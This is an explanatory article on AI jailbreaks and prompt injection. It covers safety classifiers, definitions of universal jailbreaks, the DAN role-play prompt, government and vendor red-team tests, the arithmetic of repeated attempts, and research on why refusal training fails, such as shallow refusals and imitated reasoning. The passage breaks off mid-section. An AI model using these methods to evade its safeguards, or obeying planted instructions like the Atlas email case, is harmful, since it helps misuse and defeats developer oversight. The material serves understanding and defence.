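# Living with jailbreaks: why every chatbot is assumed to be breakable, and what that means as models grow more dangerous

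## What is a jailbreak, and what makes one universal?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that makes its safeguards fail, so that the model helps with something its developer meant to block. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to continue whatever text a person gives them. Their developers want them to refuse some requests, such as those for working ransomware or instructions for making a nerve agent. Safeguards are the measures meant to prevent such misuse. Since 2023, developers, testers and users have come to assume that somebody will get past them.

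In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced that its model Claude Fable 5 was going back on sale after a suspension, while acknowledging that full robustness to jailbreaks is "probably impossible" for any AI model. Whether releasing it was reasonable depends on the kind of jailbreak, because the word covers everything from getting a chatbot to swear to getting accurate, step-by-step help with a pathogen.

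### How a chatbot refuses, and how the refusal fails

A language model that has only learned to continue text has no particular tendency to refuse requests about weapons. Developers add that tendency afterwards through refusal training. They train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or score its answers and adjust it towards the ones they prefer, until it is likely to decline. This training doesn't give the model a list of forbidden topics to check, or remove what it learned about chemistry. A jailbreak is a prompt worded or arranged to prevent the learned tendency to refuse from taking effect.

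A safety classifier is a separate automated system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a pair built at Anthropic. One reads the user's request. The other reads the answer as the model writes it, estimates at every word or word fragment how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and cuts the answer off once the estimate crosses a threshold. The researchers trained both on artificial examples, which they generated from a written list of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. In an automated test on jailbreak attempts kept out of the training data, the model refused 14% of the attempts on its own and more than 95% with the classifiers.

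An attacker who faces both safeguards has to persuade the model to answer and also make the exchange look harmless to the classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers could exploit a classifier that read answers in isolation, because some disguised answers make sense only alongside the question. The team's newer classifier reads the two together. Disguise can also make a jailbroken model noticeably less capable. When the team tested Claude Opus 4 on a hard set of science questions under two such attacks, its score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other.

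Setting the classifier's threshold takes judgement, and cybersecurity makes this harder because much of the knowledge is dual use, meaning it has both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic gives the example of scanning a codebase for flaws, which defenders do routinely but which may also be the first step of an attack. For Fable 5, the company chose to block many requests that were probably harmless, a buffer it calls a safety margin. For users, this margin results in false positives, which are harmless requests that the safeguard blocks.

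The margin also makes it harder to say what counts as a jailbreak. If a prompt gets past the classifier but obtains only material from the margin, Anthropic calls it a minor jailbreak. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour and little else. Developers and attackers sometimes disagree about whether a jailbreak has occurred. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed success shortly after the model's launch and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak.

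### Prompt injection and altered models

People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, in which a model working for someone else reads instructions an attacker has planted in text. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a simple example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in his CV that tells the model to approve him. The recruiter is the victim. The trick can work because a language model receives its instructions and the material it should process as one run of text, and enforces no boundary between them. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) named this hidden-text variety "indirect prompt injection", when most attackers were still working on their own chatbot sessions.

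*SoK* (2026), a study that maps prompt-injection attacks, defines a jailbreak by its goal and target and an injection by its mechanism, so the two overlap but neither contains the other. Someone who tricks a shop's support bot into recommending a competitor has carried out an injection but not a jailbreak, because they broke only the shop's rules. Using a cleverly framed request to get forbidden information from a model is a jailbreak but not an injection if no business has given the model instructions to override. Not everyone uses the terms this way. Willison (2024), the programmer who coined "prompt injection", complained that people kept using it when they meant jailbreaking, while Pillar Security, a vendor, points out that two standard catalogues of attacks, from OWASP and MITRE, classify jailbreaking as a form of injection.

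Altering the model itself is also different from jailbreaking it. Anyone can download, run and change the files of an open-weight model. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that basic techniques cheaply remove such a model's refusal training, that whoever runs it can switch off any classifier, and that the developer cannot patch a copy on someone else's machine. Someone with that much control has little need for a jailbreak. Jailbreaks matter most for closed models, where attackers must use the same channel as other customers and the developer can watch them and respond.

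### Three meanings of "universal"

Most testers use "universal jailbreak" to mean a single reusable technique that works against a given model on most harmful requests in a domain, such as cyberattack or biology. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who leads the safeguards team at AISI, likens it to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information out of a model, and contrasts it with a model saying something toxic once.

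Other people call a technique universal when it works on many models. "Transferable" is a clearer word for that, since a technique can be universal without being transferable. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, ran the same attacks against four leading models in July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these attacks were universal against Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none were universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

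Universal jailbreakability is the claim that every deployed model has some jailbreak that a determined person can find. This does not imply that any single jailbreak works on every model. It also does not require universal jailbreaks, since one narrow jailbreak per model would make the claim true. Anthropic drew this distinction in a statement on access to its models, saying that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks and that someone would probably find universal ones in time.

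AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested, which is more than the claim requires. But they tested only a selection of systems, the report covers models released up to October 2025, and no number of successful attacks can prove a statement about every model.

### How many requests are enough?

Testers roughly agree on what a universal jailbreak is but disagree on the exact threshold. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's public summary of its tests, requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Timm and colleagues sort the requests into five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber) and count a technique as universal if it meets the threshold in any one of them.

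Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic define a universal jailbreak more loosely, as one that reliably works on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain" and draws out highly detailed answers. For their harder test, the company invited people, called red-teamers, to try to break the safeguards. They had to get answers to all ten harmful queries, each with at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. A stricter variant required a level of detail similar to the unrestricted model's. Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, used eight queries. They called an attack a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of them at half the detail, and "universal" only if it got answers to all eight.

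AISI counts a technique as universal if it works across a range of malicious requests, with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. It sets no percentage. A shorter AISI account of the same findings refers to a range of harmful request categories, which, taken literally, is a broader requirement.

These choices change how many jailbreaks count as universal. In the tests by Cunningham and colleagues, red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the older classifier system, but only four of them worked on every query. An attack that worked on seven of the eight queries would comfortably pass FAR.AI's threshold and fail Anthropic's. When one company reports no universal jailbreaks and an outside tester reports dozens for a rival, part of the gap may come from different definitions. FAR.AI avoids this problem within its own ranking by applying one threshold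 to every model.

### Success rates, costs and repeated attempts

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, on which an attack gets a harmful answer. The two can differ when each request is tried more than once. In AISI's 2024 tests, four models gave harmful responses in 90% to 100% of cases when researchers ran the same attack patterns five times in a row, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*. Models also answer some harmful requests without any jailbreak, so the success rate alone doesn't show how much the attack added. MLCommons, a consortium that publishes benchmarks, therefore reports the difference between a model's performance with and without an attack.

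Cost to jailbreak is the time or money an attacker needs to find a working jailbreak. AISI counts hours of expert work, which Davies calls a rough metric. FAR.AI estimates what an attacker using its toolkit would spend, from tens of dollars for the weakest model to more than $14,000 for the strongest. These dollar figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, and nobody has offered one for sale at those prices.

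Cost and success rate are connected by simple arithmetic. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability 1% and that attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. One attempt fails with probability 0.99. Two in a row fail with probability 0.99 × 0.99, and 300 in a row with probability 0.99^300, which is about 0.05. The chance of at least one success is the remainder:

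1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

If a model refuses 99 times in 100, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of success, and half of all such attackers would succeed by the 69th attempt. If the developer cuts the success rate per attempt to 0.1%, the chance over 300 attempts drops to 26%, but 3,000 attempts bring it back to 95%. Software can easily make that many attempts, and FAR.AI's toolkit ran several hundred thousand prompts. By the same reasoning, a 90% success rate within five attempts requires a success rate of only 37% on each.

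The same calculation, run in reverse, gives a tester a lower bound on the effort needed to break a model that nobody has broken. If 1,000 independently chosen techniques all fail, then working techniques are probably rarer than about 3 in 1,000, since at that rate all 1,000 would fail less than one time in twenty. An attacker choosing at random should then expect to need more than 300 trials. Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and published a statistical lower bound for the models that resisted them all, corrected for redundant candidates.

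The correction is needed because real attempts are seldom independent. Sending one blocked prompt 300 times to a classifier that returns the same result each time amounts to a single attempt. An average success rate can also combine techniques that differ widely. If one technique in a hundred always works and the rest never do, an attacker who picks one at random and keeps repeating it has a 1% chance of success, however many times they try. In cases like these, the formula overstates the attacker's chance of success.

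It understates the danger when the attacker learns. Someone who studies each refusal and adjusts the next prompt has a better chance on attempt 200 than on attempt 1. FAR.AI left such adaptive attacks out of its tests, as its researcher Adam Gleave explains in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, so its dollar figures are probably too high for a skilled attacker. Developers also learn, and may ban the account or fix the vulnerability during the attack. Cunningham and colleagues counted 13 vulnerabilities from 695,000 queries, roughly one for every 53,000, but the people writing those queries refined their prompts as they went. That rate describes the yield of a long effort and is a poor guide to the odds of any single prompt.

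### How reliable does a refusal have to be?

A safeguard that works 99% of the time is good enough when the request is for a crude joke. A user who gets the joke on the hundredth try does little harm, and tightening the safeguard further would mostly annoy people with harmless requests. The same safeguard is close to no barrier against someone trying to build a weapon, because that person has a reason to make 300 attempts and can reuse or share whatever works.

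The weapon-maker also needs much more from the model, which helps the defender. Sharma and colleagues describe what a non-expert would need for a model to give significant uplift, meaning that it adds much to what the person could already do with other tools. The answers must be reliable, because a non-expert cannot check them. They must also cover nearly every step where the person needs guidance, and be specific enough to act on. If a project has 20 such steps and a technique unlocks each with an independent probability of 75%, the chance of getting all 20 is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. This understates the risk, since the attacker can retry a step or look for the missing piece elsewhere, and an expert who lacks a single piece may need only a narrow jailbreak. But the need for so many correct answers explains why developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, and why a technique that garbles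 a quarter of the answers is far less useful to a novice than its success rate suggests.

Developers have worked harder to block some kinds of harmful request than others. Davies reports that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse, but only about ten minutes on other harmful requests. A release-day screenshot of a new model's vile output is therefore weak evidence that it would help someone grow a pathogen.

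## How did jailbreaks come to be taken for granted?

Before ChatGPT, companies sometimes withdrew chatbots whose problematic answers made headlines, as Microsoft did with Tay and Meta did with Galactica (The Washington Post, *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN*, 2023). Users began trying to make ChatGPT break its own rules as soon as OpenAI released it in November 2022, according to Getahun's *Breaking ChatGPT* (2023). Many succeeded, but OpenAI left the chatbot online and kept updating it. The company responded to later jailbreaks in much the same way, though over the next three years it became less hopeful about finding a complete fix.

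### DAN and the hobbyists

The best-known early jailbreak came from Walker, a 22-year-old college student who gave The Washington Post only his first name. In December 2022 he posted a prompt on Reddit that got ChatGPT to play a character named DAN, for "Do Anything Now", who ignored the usual rules. Much of DAN's output was silly, such as a claim that the CIA was behind Kennedy's assassination and a prediction of the exact minute in 2045 when AI would escape human control. But it also included opinions on Hitler and an answer to a question about torture.

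Within days, some users found the prompt had stopped working. Walker and others suspected OpenAI was closing the loopholes he had found. The company declined to comment on DAN, but Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, had told the newspaper in December that OpenAI was updating ChatGPT's model every week. Reddit users reworded the prompt until it worked again and numbered their versions like software releases. DAN 5.0 went viral in February 2023.

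By April, jailbreakers had a website, Jailbreak Chat, where they could submit jailbreaks, try other people's and vote on how well they worked. Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*, profiled Alex Albert, the computer science student who ran the site. Albert also wrote a newsletter that he said had several thousand followers. He compared getting a forbidden answer to unlocking the next level of a game.

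Some of the answers people wanted were harmless. Albert thought that a jailbroken ChatGPT wrote better imitations of Hemingway. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, used a jailbreak to make it predict the winner of a college basketball tournament, which it had tended to avoid doing. Getting around a safeguard that blocks a basketball forecast feels more like fixing an annoyance than breaching security. Jenna Burrell, of the research group Data & Society, placed the hobby in a tradition dating to the 1950s, when enthusiasts learned to manipulate the phone system. She saw mostly "playful hacker behavior", though she thought it could take less playful forms.

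An OpenAI spokesperson told Metz that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from the results, but would warn, suspend or ban users who kept breaking its policies. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, shared one of Albert's posts and wrote that "democratized red teaming is one reason we deploy these models". He said the company was considering paying people to report weak spots.

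Brockman treats a public jailbreak as a useful test result. His reasoning holds if people share what they find and little harm occurs before the company fixes the problem. The first condition fails when a criminal keeps a working prompt to himself instead of posting it on Reddit, as a hobbyist might. The amount of harm depends on what the model can do, and Brockman expected the stakes to rise "a *lot* over time".

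### What OpenAI conceded about GPT-4

OpenAI had already acknowledged the problem in the system card, or safety report, that it published with GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 System Card* explains that OpenAI had people try to get around the model's intended behaviour and then trained the model on what they found. This made it more robust but "does not fully solve the problem" of jailbreaks, and the card includes two examples that worked on the released model. OpenAI has revised the card since the launch, so some of the wording may be later. But the launch announcement, which Willison quoted, was similarly frank, claiming "best-ever results (though far from perfect)" on factuality, steerability and staying within guardrails.

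OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for disallowed content. It described the release as a balance between reducing risk, allowing good uses and learning from deployment. It intended monitoring, warnings and bans to catch some of what refusal training missed. *GPT-4 Release*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, listed patches against future jailbreaks alongside these measures as part of OpenAI's routine work.

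OpenAI also wrote in the card that as models' capabilities and risks grew, it would become critical for safeguards to achieve "extremely high degrees of reliability". Above a "safety critical threshold", developers would need assurance that a model was sufficiently safe. OpenAI didn't say how reliable the safeguards would have to be, or where the threshold was.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more optimistic in an interview that month with the podcaster Lex Fridman. According to a listener's notes, *Sam Altman on GPT-4, ChatGPT, and the Future of AI*, he said the company wanted to give users a lot of control within broad limits, and that jailbreaking showed it hadn't yet managed this. He said people would need jailbreaks less as the company got better at it, and pointed out that few people still bothered to jailbreak iPhones.

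This was a prediction about demand. If ChatGPT willingly forecasts basketball results, Riedl has no reason to jailbreak it. But someone who wants a weapon still has a reason, because no developer intends to satisfy that request. More permissive models could therefore end most jailbreaking without stopping the people who worry developers most.

### From forum posts to government tests

In July 2023, the academic paper *Jailbroken* tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 after their developers had updated them to resist jailbreaks. It identified two general reasons why safety training fails and used them to design attacks. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful prompts, including every prompt in a set from the developers' own red-teaming, which earlier safety work had specifically targeted. Evidently, training a model to refuse a request in one form had not taught it to refuse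 it in others.

That month Zou and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which described an automated attack that carried over between models. Forum users had written their prompts by hand and often had to start again with each new model. Now a program could search for prompts, and a single prompt might work against several companies' products. In June 2026 Willison was still wondering, in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, whether Anthropic had ever successfully dealt with this class of attack.

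In April 2024, government researchers at AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, ran similar tests on the safeguards of four models that the public was already using. They prepared one attack for each model, tuned it on a small set of questions and tested it on different ones. They deliberately kept the attacks basic, using only the ordinary access that developers sell to customers. Some of the harmful questions came from a public benchmark, and AISI wrote the rest to ask for information that a harmless user would be unlikely to need.

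Every model complied with almost every question at least once in five attempts. Engadget's *UK's AI Safety Institute easily jailbreaks major LLMs* put the compliance rate at 98% to 100%, a narrower range than Infosecurity Magazine reported. Without any attack, one model answered up to 28% of AISI's own harmful questions.

AISI also asked the models harmless questions on similar subjects, with and without the attacks, and found that the attacks did not substantially reduce the share of correct answers. An attacker in 2024 could apparently get past the safeguards without making the answers much worse. In Anthropic's 2026 classifier study, by contrast, Claude Opus 4 lost much of its accuracy under the disguises the team tested.

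AISI sent each developer detailed findings about its model and published the results with the models' names replaced by colours. Readers could see that all the models had failed, but no company had to defend its own result in public. AISI didn't call for any model to be withdrawn, and it said that its work offered no assurance that a model was "safe" or "unsafe".

The other results from the same exercise help explain why the finding caused little alarm. The models could solve hacking exercises written for high-school students but struggled with those for university students, and none completed a software task that would take a human expert more than a few hours. Jailbreaking one was therefore of limited use to a skilled attacker. The biology and chemistry results were less reassuring, since several models answered expert-written questions about as well as people with PhDs. Producing a weapon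 takes much more than answering questions, but weak safeguards matter more when a model can give expert-level answers.

### Resistance becomes a score

Developers also began to report jailbreak resistance as one measurement among many. In the *o1 System Card*, which covered its first reasoning models in 2024, OpenAI claimed state-of-the-art results on certain safety benchmarks, including resistance to "known jailbreaks". The *GPT-4.5 System Card* describes two tests of this resistance for a later model. One used jailbreaks written by human red-teamers, and the other used StrongReject, an academic benchmark of common attacks from published research.

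For StrongReject, OpenAI scored how safely a model behaved against the most effective 10% of jailbreak techniques for each harmful prompt, which is much stricter than averaging over all of them. A model that resisted nine techniques out of ten and gave way completely to the tenth would average 90% but score zero on this measure. The measure is meant to reflect what a competent attacker would do, but it covers only techniques that the testers already have, and the attacks in *Jailbroken* had outperformed existing ones because they were new.

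OpenAI also ran its jailbreak tests on Anthropic's Claude models and found that they did less well than its own o3 and o4-mini, though in one scenario the two companies' models did equally well once the testers allowed for mistakes by the automated grader. The tests compared how well the models resisted jailbreaks, and neither company needed a perfect score to keep selling its models. Anthropic was also narrowing its aims, and built its Constitutional Classifiers mainly to stop universal jailbreaks in the most dangerous fields.

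### GPT-5's first day

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after about 5,000 hours of red-teaming. It had trained the model with a new method, safe-completion, which it said improved safety and gave more helpful answers than refusal training. Within a day, at least three groups of researchers said they had jailbroken it, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*.

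All three groups were security companies. NeuralTrust reported that it obtained instructions for a Molotov cocktail after three messages, and Tenable got the same after four. SPLX ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios and gave GPT-5 a safety score of 13.6% when the model had no safety instructions beyond its training. The score rose to 57.1% with basic safety instructions. A business that builds a product on the model can add such instructions itself, so the lower score describes the model before anyone has added them.

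These claims are fairly weak evidence of danger. Companies that sell AI security have a commercial reason to break a famous new model quickly, and how to make a petrol bomb is widely known. But Albert had told Metz in April 2023 about a prompt that could get the same instructions from GPT-4, so the claims do show that OpenAI had not blocked an obvious request in more than two years of work. OpenAI's own tests had given little reason to expect an improvement, since GPT-5 performed about as well on StrongReject as o3 and the older GPT-4o.

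OpenAI kept selling GPT-5. A spokesperson told SC Media that the company was "continually improving safeguards" to make its models more robust against exploits such as jailbreaks. OpenAI was treating jailbreaks much as software companies treat bugs, as flaws to keep reducing after the product is released.

Press coverage had also become more matter-of-fact. In 2023 The Washington Post ran a long feature on DAN that had to explain what a jailbreak was, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, filed the article under the title "Users Bypassed ChatGPT's Content Filters with Ease". SC Media's GPT-5 story was a short item for security professionals. A few articles are not enough to show that journalists had lost interest. A reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 did become national news in June 2026, but by then the US government had acted on the report, which made it a much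 bigger story than the jailbreak alone.

### The concession on prompt injection

In December 2025, a British government agency and OpenAI both said that prompt injection, the planting of instructions in text that a model reads, would probably never go away.

The first statement came from David C at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who thought it dangerously reassuring to compare prompt injection with SQL injection. According to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), the NCSC had suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might become the SQL injection of the future. In SQL injection, someone types database commands into an ordinary field on a website, and the database carries them out. The attack emerged in the 1990s, peaked around 2010 and is now rare because programmers learned to keep commands separate from data. David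 C argued that language models have no equivalent way to separate them.

He advised organisations to treat prompt injection as a residual risk, meaning a risk that remains after safeguards and that someone must decide whether to accept. He also advised them to use ordinary software to limit what the model can do, and to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" the attack. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he wrote, it may not be a good use for a language model.

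Two weeks later, OpenAI reached a similar view of the problem but drew a different conclusion. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) concerns a web browser with an agent mode, in which the model clicks and types on the user's behalf. OpenAI had trained another model to attack the agent, and that model found a new class of working attacks. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a planted email and instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

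OpenAI retrained the agent against these attacks, gave the new version to every Atlas user and kept agent mode available. It compared prompt injection to online scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company said it aimed to reduce real-world risk and keep making attacks harder. It also asked users to stay logged out of websites where possible, check before approving important actions and give the agent narrow instructions.

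OpenAI and David C both accept that the weakness is permanent, but only David C says it may rule out some uses. OpenAI acknowledged that agent mode "expands the security threat surface" and relied on updates and user caution to keep the risk acceptable. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) reported that this concession raised doubts about whether such agents could ever work safely on the open web.

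Neither statement was strictly about jailbreaks. David C's argument depends on models' inability to separate instructions from data, but a model that could separate them could still fail to recognise a disguised request from its user. In June 2026, Anthropic addressed jailbreaks directly, saying that perfect resistance to them was not currently possible.

### What OpenAI promised

Most of the public statements above came from OpenAI, so they are best read as the record of one company.

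| Date | Speaker | Claim | Consequence for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Mira Murati, to The Washington Post | OpenAI now updates ChatGPT's model every week | ChatGPT stayed online, and some DAN prompts stopped working |
| March 2023 | OpenAI, GPT-4 system card | Training "does not fully solve the problem" of jailbreaks | OpenAI released GPT-4 with monitoring and bans |
| March 2023 | Sam Altman, to Lex Fridman | People will need jailbreaks less as models improve | GPT-4 stayed on sale |
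| April 2023 | Greg Brockman, quoted by Metz | Public red-teaming is one reason to deploy models | OpenAI considered paying for reports of weak spots |
| 2024 | OpenAI, o1 system card | State-of-the-art results on some tests, including known jailbreaks | OpenAI released the models |
| August 2025 | OpenAI spokesperson, to SC Media | OpenAI is "continually improving safeguards" | GPT-5 stayed on sale |
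| December 2025 | OpenAI, on Atlas | Prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" | OpenAI shipped an update and kept agent mode running |

None of these statements is a promise that a model will be impossible to jailbreak. Altman's prediction comes closest to an early hope that OpenAI later gave up, but the events of 2025 don't clearly refute it. The companies that jailbroke GPT-5 in a day were testing it and didn't need the instructions they obtained. Ordinary users may well have had less reason to jailbreak it than Walker and Albert had to jailbreak the first ChatGPT.

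The more important commitment, in the GPT-4 system card, is that safeguards would need "extremely high degrees of reliability" as models became more dangerous. By December 2025, when OpenAI wrote about an agent that could send money and delete files, its stated goal was to make attacks harder. The two aims are compatible if attacks become hard enough to deter nearly everyone. But the card gives no figure for "extremely high", so readers can't use it to tell whether OpenAI has kept to that standard or quietly lowered it.

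## Why has nobody built a chatbot that cannot be jailbroken?

A chatbot that only gave answers from an approved list could meet any standard of reliability. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) discusses a similar design and concedes that the model would then work like a large lookup table. But people use chatbots because they can handle requests that nobody anticipated, and a developer cannot check those requests in advance. Some researchers have looked for the gaps that training leaves in a flexible model's refusals, and others have tried to prove that some gaps will always remain.

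### What training leaves open

The 2023 paper *Jailbroken* traces the weakness to two features of how developers train models. One is that they train a model towards several goals at once: continuing text plausibly, following instructions and avoiding harm. These goals usually agree, but an attacker can word a harmful request so that refusing would go against the first two, and the training for those may outweigh the safety training. To check that the wording was responsible, the researchers replaced the key phrase in one prompt with a neutral one, and GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. When they reversed the instructions in another prompt, GPT-4 gave no harmful answers to the test requests.

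The other feature is the narrow coverage of safety training, which uses far fewer examples than the huge and varied body of text from which a model learns language. The model therefore learns to follow requests in many forms that the safety examples never included. If a harmful request takes one of those forms, the model may understand it well enough to answer but not have learned to refuse it. *Jailbroken* calls this mismatched generalisation.

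Larger models would not obviously help with either problem. The conflict between goals comes from what developers train the model to do, so it remains at any size. A more capable model understands more kinds of input, which widens the gap in coverage unless safety training expands to cover them too. *Jailbroken* therefore argues for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect.

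Both explanations fit the evidence but are still hypotheses. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the reasons safeguards fail as "insufficiently understood".

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) offer a more specific explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They gave 330 harmful instructions to two small open-weight chat models, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma. Each model began its answer with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I am unable" more than 96% of the time.

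The team then tested versions of the same models without safety training, which gave harmful answers to 69% and 85% of the instructions. When the researchers forced every answer to begin with a stock refusal, the most effective phrase cut those rates to 2% and 1%. The models had learned from ordinary text that people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" seldom go on to help.

The researchers also gave safety-trained models the opening of a harmful answer to continue. As the opening got longer, the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%. They then compared the probabilities that versions of a model with and without safety training gave to each successive word, and found that the training had mostly changed the probabilities at the start of an answer.

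Qi and colleagues think models learn this shortcut because nothing in training discourages it. People who write example answers don't write any that begin to help with a crime and then stop. Later in training, the developer scores answers the model writes. If those already begin with a refusal, the model almost never gets a low score for what it would have written after a harmful beginning.

### Models that go by style

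Prompt injection is possible because a model receives instructions and other material as one run of text. Developers label each part as coming from the user, a web page or the model's own earlier reasoning. The labels are supposed to determine how much authority each part has, so that the model can use information from a web page without following instructions in it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines what happens to these labels inside models.

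Researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify each passage's label from a model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the labels. The researchers then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening that included the model's reasoning. On average, it gave the reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when they labelled the whole conversation as the user's words. The model's internal activity depended on how the text was written, and the label made almost no difference.

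A model generally acts on its own reasoning without examining it again, which is a security problem if an attacker can imitate that reasoning. When Ye and colleagues put such imitations into a user's message, six OpenAI models gave harmful answers about 60% of the time on average. The same models had answered at most 4% of harmful requests under standard attacks. Even the most resistant of the six complied with 17%. Absurd justifications worked nearly as well as plausible ones, so the models were apparently not weighing the argument. When the team kept the argument but rewrote the imitations in a different style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

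Before the model had written a word, the probe could also predict which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to trick a model into leaking a file, the success rate was 2% where the probe measured the least confusion about who was speaking and 70% where it measured the most.

A model might resist a planted instruction because it correctly recognises who wrote it, or because the instruction resembles attacks from its training. Ye and colleagues believe that current defences mostly rely on this resemblance, which would explain why new attacks keep getting through. Role confusion, in which the model mistakes who wrote a piece of text, can't explain every jailbreak, since many don't involve pretending to be a more trusted speaker.

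All of these are faults in how developers have trained models so far, so they don't show that a better method would fail too. Showing that would take a proof, and three groups have offered one.

### Why rare behaviour may be a few sentences away

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved:

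P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P is the model's overall distribution of text, P₋ is the badly behaved source, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the bad source's share before any prompt. Safety training makes α very small. But models adapt to their context, so a passage typical of the bad source raises the probability that the next sentence will come from it too.

Suppose the bad source starts at odds of one to a million, and it is ten times as likely as the good source to produce each sentence of a prompt. By Bayes' rule, each sentence multiplies those odds by ten.

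| Sentences in the prompt | Odds of the bad source | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| 3 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 6 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 7 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 9 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

If better training made the bad source a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need only three more sentences. The prompt length needed grows with the logarithm of the rarity, so a short prompt can still produce a behaviour that almost never appears in normal use.

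The theorem makes this general. It scores behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and makes two assumptions about the bad source. Its average score must be no higher than some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. And each sentence it produces must favour it over the good source by more than a fixed amount β on average, measured as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Then for any small margin ε there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is:

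(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

In the example, β is the natural logarithm of ten, about 2.3. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives 7.6 sentences. As in the example, the proof uses a prompt drawn from the bad source, so evidence for that source builds up until it dominates.

Wolf and colleagues extend the result to some common defences. If the developer adds protective instructions, the attacker's prompt has to grow in proportion to the length of those instructions. If the developer generates many answers and shows only the best behaved, the prompt has to grow with the logarithm of the number of answers, so the attacker in the example needs three more sentences when the developer picks the best of 1,000. A back-and-forth conversation is harder for the attacker, because each refusal enters the context as evidence for the good source.

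The team tried the method on a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. About three sentences were enough to change how agreeably it behaved. The researchers could not extract a bad source from the model, so they trained a copy to behave badly and used the text it wrote.

How far the theorem applies depends mainly on whether real models divide up in this way. A language model normally gives every possible sentence some probability, however small, so it is hard to rule out bad sentences completely. But the theorem requires something much stronger, a source that stays bad after every possible prompt. A model that reliably recovered whenever a conversation turned harmful might contain no such source. Wolf and colleagues present the two-source picture as one way to make the problem analysable, and leave tests of how well real models fit it to later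 work.

The traits they tested, such as disagreeableness, also require no expertise. The theorem guarantees only that a model can be made to behave in a certain way, so a model that has become willing to discuss pathogens may still get the biology wrong.

In the experiments, the estimated value of β was five times larger for a model with safety training than for one without it. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, so that each sentence of a hostile prompt has a greater effect.

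### Why a filter cannot reliably judge meaning

The theorem does not cover a separate filter that reads the prompt or the answer. Glukhov and colleagues give three reasons to think that a filter will always miss something if it has to judge what a text means.

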